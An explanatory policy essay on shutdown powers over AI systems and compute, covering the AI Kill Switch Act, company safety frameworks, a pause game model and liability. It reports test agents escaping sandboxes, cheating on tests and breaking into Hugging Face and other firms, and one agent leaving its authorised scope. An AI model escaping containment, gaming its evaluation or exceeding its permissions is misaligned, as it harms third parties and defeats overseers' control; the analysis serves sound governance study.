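# Legal power to shut down AI systems and computing hardware, compared with voluntary safeguards

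## What can be switched off, and who can do it

Shutting down an AI system means stopping either the software or the computers it runs on. Most advanced systems can be shut down without special equipment because they don't run on users' own machines. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question goes to a data centre, where a model produces the answer. The company that runs the model can refuse the question, close the user's account, or withdraw the model from everyone.

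In July 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require the largest AI companies to maintain shutdown capabilities and would let the government order their use. "Kill switch" is the press's name for what engineers would call a shutdown capability, meaning an operator's technical means of limiting, suspending or stopping a model. What an operator can shut down depends on the parts of the AI system and who controls each of them.

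### Models, weights and compute

A model consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A model becomes an agent when its operator also lets it take actions, such as running code or sending requests over a network, through many steps without a person approving each one.

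Training and inference both need computing power ("compute"), which in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, need a great deal of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper about cloud computing providers, describes clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips.

Much of the difficulty with switching off AI systems comes from their weights. A model's weights are a file, and whoever has a copy and enough compute can run the model, whatever happens to the original. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download such an open-weight model and load it onto other machines, as Exame explained in *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Cutting the power to a data centre stops only the copies running there.

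### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. An intrusion at the company in July 2026 set off much of that year's argument about shutdown.

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests with reduced safeguards, on machines meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly apart from one another. The agents got past both restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and names attempts to cheat on the test as a main cause. METR, an independent AI evaluator, estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. According to Exame, METR cautioned that the logs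 did not capture all of the activity.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from end to end, in more than 17,000 recorded events. The company said it did not know which model was behind it. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day. By then it had begun stopping the test runs. It also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some training.

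For about a week, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not know it needed to, while Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only protect its own systems. OpenAI owned the test runs and controlled the model, and it began stopping runs on the day of the alert. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several earlier signs. OpenAI's own account includes some of them: one team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet in late May, and the leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know the significance of what that team had seen. Testing resumed after repairs. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can escape a test environment unobserved, but much weaker evidence that an operator who noticed them would be unable to stop them.

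Other laboratories also disclosed breaches that summer. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and Meta admitted a similar case in August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google later confirmed that one of its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May (Willison, 2026). Containment failed at Anthropic and Meta because configuration errors left the internet open to the models, according to Reuters, whereas OpenAI's agents reached it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

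### Where a system can be stopped

The mildest step is to close or restrict a user's account. The developer does this without affecting other users. It works only if the developer can identify the dangerous account.

A developer can also disable a single capability and leave the rest of the model in service, often by using filters that inspect requests and refuse some of them. These filters can block legitimate work. When Hugging Face staff investigating the attack submitted the intruder's logs to commercial models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked them, because a log full of attack commands looks much the same whoever sends it. The team moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, where no provider's filter applied. An attacker could avoid the filters in the same way.

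The next level is the whole model service, which is what most people picture when they hear of a kill switch. The developer stops processing new requests from anyone, or slows the service by cutting its compute. Other firms build products on these models, so under the AI Kill Switch Act a developer might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version, according to Anadolu Agency.

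Training runs and internal tests are less visible because they have no outside users. Hardly anyone beyond the company would notice one starting or stopping, and the developer is usually the only party able to intervene. California's attorney general described one example in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, in IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that an agent left its test environment during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly caught this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major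 laboratory has identified.

Some AI developers own their data centres, but many rent from a cloud provider, which can then also shut off the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes four jobs that such a provider could do for a regulator: protect valuable models from theft, keep records, verify who its customers are, and act against those who break the rules. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of what the engineering can and cannot yet do, points out that providers already hold useful information in their ordinary billing data, such as how many chips a customer used, of what type, for how long and with how much power. Software has used signals of this sort to tell AI training apart from other work with 95% accuracy under cooperative conditions, but researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise what they are doing.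 A customer can also spread its work over several providers, so that none of them sees the total.

The last point of control is the chip. A manufacturer can choose its buyers, but it mostly loses control of a chip once it is sold. Engineers have proposed chips that would count their own operations or stop working without a valid licence. Ansari ranks such controls among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms in the survey.

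Closing an account harms almost no bystanders, but it depends on a developer that is willing, competent and still in control. A cloud provider could act against a developer that was none of these things, but doing so would also stop harmless work on the same machines. No US public authority can directly switch off a system at any of these levels. Authorities act through the companies, by regulating what they may sell and to whom, or by going to court, as California has done in asking for an injunction against OpenAI.

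### Why governments look to compute

A state that wants more control than that would most obviously look to compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out four reasons, in a form that Ansari still uses two years later. First, inspectors can find a large cluster of chips because it fills a building and draws a great deal of electricity. Second, a state can keep chips from people by holding them at a port, whereas data, algorithms and trained models can cross a border as files. Third, the law can use processing power as a measure, because engineers can count the operations that go into a training run. Fourth, a small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits, so a rule that binds those companies affects nearly everyone who wants an advanced chip.

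Lawmakers already use computing power to set legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose development took more than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices.

Each of these advantages is weaker in practice than it sounds. Electricity use does not always reveal AI training. By the figure Ansari cites, training BLOOM, an open-weight language model, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady 150 kilowatts. Frontier training runs are far larger and harder to hide, but a climate simulation can also draw heavy power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Compute counts are hard to verify because the EU, the US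 and the UK all rely on figures that developers report, and none of them has an independent technical means of checking. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. If the compute behind leading models doubles about every six months, as it had been doing, the typical frontier run grows sixteenfold in two years while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

Withholding chips is the one measure governments have tried at scale. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export rules apply at the point of sale and do not by themselves let the government track where a chip ends up or what its owner does with it. As of 1 December 2026, members of Congress were pressing for stricter rules in the year-end defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The US government has had less success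 enlisting cloud providers. An executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for those with very large clusters, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

### Safeguard, duty and power

Public debate tends to use the term "kill switch" for three different arrangements, which a product recall can illustrate. If a food company finds glass in some of its jars, it may recall them voluntarily. The law may also require every food company to print batch numbers and keep delivery records so that it can trace bad jars. And an agency may have the authority to order the jars out of shops whether or not the company agrees. A country could have any one of these arrangements without the other two.

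In AI, the company's own decision to pull the jars corresponds to a voluntary safeguard, a measure that a developer adopts and can drop without breaking the law. The batch numbers correspond to a legal duty to keep a shutdown capability. The agency's authority corresponds to the power to issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to limit, suspend or stop a model or a data centre. The AI Kill Switch Act would create both the duty and the power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to meet the kill-switch requirement and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even under that bill, the company, not an official, would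 carry out the order on its own servers, and the government would check afterwards that it had done so.

The distinction matters because each arrangement has a different weakness. A company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it wants. A legal duty to keep a shutdown capability ensures that a switch exists, but the company still decides when to use it. Such a duty would not have helped in the week when OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. A government with the power to give orders can have them applied only as precisely as the company is able to carry them out. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

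The comparison with a recall no longer holds once a developer has published its model's weights or had them stolen. The developer can still stop its own service within the hour, but it cannot recall the copies, which others can copy again. A company recalling jars has a fixed number to recover and, with good records, can hope to get most of them back.

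## Voluntary safeguards and the case against relying on them

AI companies have set most of the limits on their own frontier models. Leading developers publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that explain what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has kept to it, and can rewrite it. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law to replace this arrangement, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts that would.

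### How a safety framework works

In a typical framework, a company names a capability it considers dangerous, called the threshold, and tests its new models for it. The company promises to add protections to any model that has the capability, or to hold that model back.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises protections including filters on the model's use, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Another threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

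*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, in which a company pairs each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. Suppose a company finds that novices complete a mock weapons task twice as often with its model as with a search engine. Its framework might then require filters that stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests in an adversarial test. If the filters stop only 990, the company withholds the model until they meet the standard. An outsider with access to the results could check every step.

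In their safety frameworks, companies mostly describe the risk they will accept in words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues examined twelve of these frameworks, and all scored below 25% on defining that risk in terms an outsider could verify. Even with better definitions, a company can test only for dangers it has thought of, and nine of the twelve scored zero on any commitment to look for others.

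The promise to hold back a model or pause its development matters most for shutdown because it is the only part of a framework that would stop anything.

### From the White House commitments to the White House Accord

The earliest industry-wide commitments contained no such promise. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. The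 White House set up no way to check that they did. Some wording was so loose that it is hard to say what would count as a breach. For example, companies would "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children.

More companies pledged to pause in May 2024, when sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues compared them.

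Anthropic had published the first framework in September 2023, and many of the others followed its model. It presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

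Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own measures match theirs. It has not promised to delay when several companies have similarly capable models and some of them are careless, which is the situation that worries it.

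The old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a clause in the policy's second version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but later decided that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing protections and replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself.

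The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such commitments from any laboratory. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

Anthropic explained its changes at length, but xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for theirs. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that the company had changed "would" to "may" throughout and removed a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify releasing a model by arguing that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI,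 Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

The next round of promises came after the Hugging Face incident, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works,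 and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of seeing that problems get fixed.

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) reproduces the accord's text, which includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The four commitments set no danger threshold and include no promise to pause. The accord is voluntary, though the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

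The external audit is potentially the most valuable of the four and also the vaguest. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method. In practice, each company can choose who examines it and how. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from tighter rules, but the objection is sound.

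### How well companies have kept their promises

Wang and colleagues scored what companies had done to meet the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

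The paper's most relevant result for shutdown concerns the security of model weights, since a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. The paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one is possible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the safeguards in question. The company may still protect its weights, and it has good reason not to publish the details of its security. Some of the high scores are also misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, although only eight of the 16 make models that produce either.

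Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the promises in the twelve frameworks against 65 demanding criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The youth of AI risk management as a field can't fully explain these low scores, because a company that copied the best feature of every competitor's framework would have scored 54%.

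The frameworks were especially weak on loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its operator did not intend and the operator cannot readily correct it. The median score for measures against it was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pausing. A high score is weak evidence of how a company will act. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

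The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded companies' behaviour more broadly. It gave seven reviewers evidence on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators and collected up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are best read as informed opinion, because the reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit and one indicator was whether a company had engaged with the institute's own survey. The finding that four companies had retreated from their pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

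All of these researchers relied largely on what the companies chose to disclose, so none could reliably tell a careless company from a secretive one.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking capability in its framework. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

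Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models in the summer of 2026. On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, stopping a training run after an agent in it reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The company then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new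 AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The pauses show that companies can hold back despite competition. OpenAI gave up a product launch that no law had forbidden. Still, each pause followed either a break-in or a warning from the company's own tests, so continuing was risky for the company. The companies also decided how long to stop, and outsiders had to take their word for what had stopped. The pauses are good evidence that a company will halt work to fix a visible problem that could hurt it, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year because of a danger to other people that its competitors were ignoring, which the old pledges were also supposed to cover.

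### Why promises may not be enough

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, yet it suffered the break-in. A company weighing the risk of an experiment will count the losses it might bear itself, but much of the damage from an uncontrolled model could fall on others. Even an honest and competent company would therefore tend to accept more risk than the public would choose. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation shift some of the losses back to the company, probably a large part when the victim is another firm with good lawyers, but they would shift back very little of the losses from a pandemic. Better-written frameworks do not solve this problem, because the company would still decide how much risk other people should bear.

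Voluntary promises also cover only the companies that make them. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) had published no framework. All six companies in the White House Accord are American, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip designer. Coverage is uneven even within the United States. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy after the White House met the largest companies in August to discuss how it would treat frontier models. A federal statute could bind every developer in the country but would do nothing directly about developers in China, so broader coverage is a much stronger argument for legislation within the United States than abroad.

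Outsiders usually can't check whether a company has kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Under Anthropic's strict rules, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and should not depend on its approval for their income. But Anthropic guarantees such a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out a significant amount of information.

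More auditing would help, and companies could arrange it without a law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits to be compulsory for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, oversight may be harder by the time voluntary audit practice matures.

A company can also withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. Some revisions are improvements, since nobody knew in 2023 which tests would be informative, but outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed its promise because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep it. Legislators can weaken a law too, but they have to do it in public, and the company bound by the law doesn't make the decision. California's SB-53 combines the two approaches by requiring a large developer to publish a framework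 and making it liable for a fine of up to $1 million if it violates that framework. This makes promises enforceable while they remain in effect, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little and to use vague wording.

Anthropic cites competition in explaining why it will no longer pause alone. Competition can also weaken standards less visibly. Under Meta's framework, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely" make an attack possible, and Google DeepMind measures danger against what is already widely available. If one company releases a risky model, the same capability in the next company's model looks less dangerous. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, they meant a simultaneous and verifiable stop by companies in several countries, including China, and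 no company offered to go first.

### A two-company game

A simple model shows why it is hard to pause first and what might change that. Two companies, A and B, are each about to train a more powerful model. Each must either pause until its safeguards are ready or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rate each outcome for the company, counting money, market position and its own exposure to an accident, with A's number first.

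| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to pause doesn't change the payoffs, so each company has good reason to doubt the other's promise.

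Now suppose a regulator fines any company that continues, and call the fine F. A company that continues gets 4 − F if its competitor pauses and 1 − F if its competitor also continues. Pausing would give it 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Pausing is therefore the better choice in both cases if the fine is certain to be imposed and F is above 1. With a fine of 1.5, for example, a company gets 2.5 or −0.5 by continuing, compared with 3 or 0 by pausing. Both companies then pause, so neither is fined.

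If the regulator catches only half of violations, the fine has to be above 2 to have the same effect. The fine also has to apply to both companies, because if only A faces it, A pauses and gets 0 while B continues and gets 4. Many American opponents of regulation fear this outcome with a Chinese company in B's place. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told a hearing on 30 September that the United States must not fall behind China, according to MeriTalk.

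The payoffs can change without a fine. If a company that continues alone gets 2 instead of the 4 in the original table, A does better by pausing when B pauses, with 3 against 2. Mutual pausing is then stable, because neither company gains by abandoning it alone. But if B continues, A still does better by continuing, with 1 against 0, so a race is also stable. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A believes that B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q to A on average and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above one half.

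Trustworthy verification could help in both respects. If inspectors could tell A within days that B had resumed training, A could resume too, and B would gain only a short head start. That might lower the payoff for resuming from 4 to 2. Regular inspections would also give A reason to believe that B will pause. The two companies might then maintain a pause without a fine. Information alone would not be enough, though, because in the original game A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing, even when it is certain that B has paused.

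Repeated play gives a similar result. Suppose the companies play the original game every few months, and each pauses until it catches the other continuing, then continues for good. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. Let d be the value a company puts on the next round relative to the current one. A company gains nothing by cheating if d is at least one third. Slower detection raises this threshold, to about 0.58 if cheating can go unnoticed for two rounds.

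The result depends most on how much a company is assumed to gain by continuing alone. If the first company to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody could close, there would be no later rounds, and catching a cheat afterwards would not help. The model also assumes only two companies, which agree on what a pause is. In reality there are more companies to watch, and the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. An agreement between competitors to hold back products might also break antitrust law. The table covers only the two companies, so an outcome that is good for both could still be bad for the public.

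OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 does not fit the table, in which pausing alone is the worst outcome. The most likely explanation is that its real payoffs were different at that moment, since another break-in could have harmed it more than a few weeks' delay. Anthropic's new policy fits better, because its promise to delay when all its competitors have strong safety measures amounts to a promise to pause if the others do. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether that condition holds. Better verification would make the promise more valuable, even if its wording stayed the same.

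### What companies can do better than regulators

Companies know their own systems better than a regulator does. After the alert in July 2026, OpenAI needed only a day to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. An agency would first have had to find out that the tests existed. Companies can also change a safeguard in an afternoon. Anthropic's first frameworks listed the controls it expected to need for more capable models. It later abandoned the lists as too rigid, but a statute that had copied them might still be in force.

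These are good reasons to let a company run its own safeguards, but weaker reasons to let it decide whether to have any. The law could require a company to act on a danger it has found and still let its engineers decide how.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a different objection. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he warns that regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" standard that companies try to meet but not exceed, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. He calls this a "false baseline of safety". He also warns that such rules could put American developers at a disadvantage, because their Chinese competitors would not have to follow them. The article cites the precedent of commercial drones, where the United States imposed years of approvals and paperwork while China set looser rules and came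 to dominate the market.

A legal minimum might lead the best companies to do less, depending on why they now do more than it would require. Some may do more because their customers or employees care about safety, and a modest law would not change that. Others may do so partly to persuade legislators that no law is needed, and they would lose that motive once a law passed. Thierer's argument is strongest for the second group.

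The limited evidence points mostly against him. Four leading companies weakened their pause pledges before any federal minimum existed, so competition on safety was not keeping those pledges in place. The Future of Life Institute also observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A longer document doesn't make a model safer, and the companies might have written it anyway, but the approaching legal duties did not visibly cause them to do less. A legislature could also reduce the risk by raising the minimum over time, or by requiring companies to justify their safeguards to an outside reviewer rather than complete a checklist.

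AI companies no longer claim that voluntary measures are sufficient. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules on the most capable systems on 2 June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that choices about frontier AI belong to "democratic processes". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several competitors agreed. In posts quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Trump scornfully asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Industry leaders might do so because they expect it to hurt smaller competitors more. The executives' statements are therefore useful evidence that self-regulation has limits, but not a reason to adopt the rules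 they prefer.

### Liability as an alternative

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shares that suspicion. He opposes letting AI companies write their own regulations or giving them an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate. Under a plan he outlined in late September 2026, companies would be liable if they designed an agent recklessly and it did damage, and users would be liable if they deployed one recklessly. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. As of MeriTalk's report on 30 September, it was unclear when Hawley would introduce the plan as a bill.

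Liability moves the cost of an accident from third parties back to the company that could have prevented it, without requiring officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous or which safeguards work. A company that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to build a shutdown capability and to use it early.

Much of Hawley's plan depends on the word "reckless", which in law generally means that someone knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Negligence is easier to prove, because a plaintiff need only show that a reasonable person would have taken more care. Strict liability requires no fault. In the Hugging Face incident, the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May would help a plaintiff prove recklessness, but the fact that the company's leaders did not know the signs' significance would help OpenAI. A standard based on what a company knew may reward it for not finding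 out about risks, so Hawley's plan would probably work better against hidden failures if it used negligence.

In the two-company game, liability is an uncertain fine. If courts would make a company pay in one case out of four, the award has to be above 4 to have the same effect as a certain fine above 1. A company also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Damages could plausibly deter break-ins at other firms, but they are a poor deterrent for a catastrophe that would cause more damage than the company is worth or leave no functioning court in which to sue. The prospect of a later lawsuit also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model while it is doing harm, unless a court grants an injunction in time.

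### US nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry, though not on its own. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes the institute and takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. The institute sends experienced inspectors, many on loan from other operators, to examine each plant. It grades what they find and presents the results to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

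This gave the operators inspectors who know the work and have no reason to protect the plant they are inspecting. AI companies lack such inspectors. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the following years, but the decline can't all be credited to the institute, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, tightened its own rules in the same period.

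The case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests how much the institute relied on the commission. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down, and it could not reopen without the government's consent. The institute then pressed the owner's board to deal with the management problem, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

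OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on safety. Its members averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, against 41% for the other companies, but this may be because companies that already do more are more likely to join. The signatories of the White House Accord also agreed to meet and set common standards.

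The nuclear operators had an easier task. Most sold electricity in separate territories and lost nothing by telling each other about a faulty valve, whereas a frontier developer that shares a weakness in its training methods may be helping a direct competitor. Every American reactor also needed a federal licence, so an operator could not ignore the institute's standards for long without attracting the commission's attention, while an AI developer that ignored its peers would not risk losing a licence.

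## Shutdown duties and orders in US bills and state laws

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the US government narrower power over the largest AI developers than a licensing system like the one for nuclear reactors. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The secretary of homeland security would exercise this power through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks.

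The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a draft dated 13 July, so some of its wording may differ from the bill Lieu introduced ten days later. Its main thresholds, deadlines and fines match those in PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislative tracker's summary of H.R. 9917.

### Which companies the bill would cover

In the draft, an AI system is a "covered technology" if its development used more than $100 million of compute. A "covered entity" is a company that operates such a technology, or a product containing it, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

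One interviewee told TechTarget that few companies would reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure ordinary businesses that only use AI. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory could spend $5 billion training a model, use it only for its own research and stay outside the law. A start-up with a popular new model would also be outside the law until the January after its first year with $500 million in revenue.

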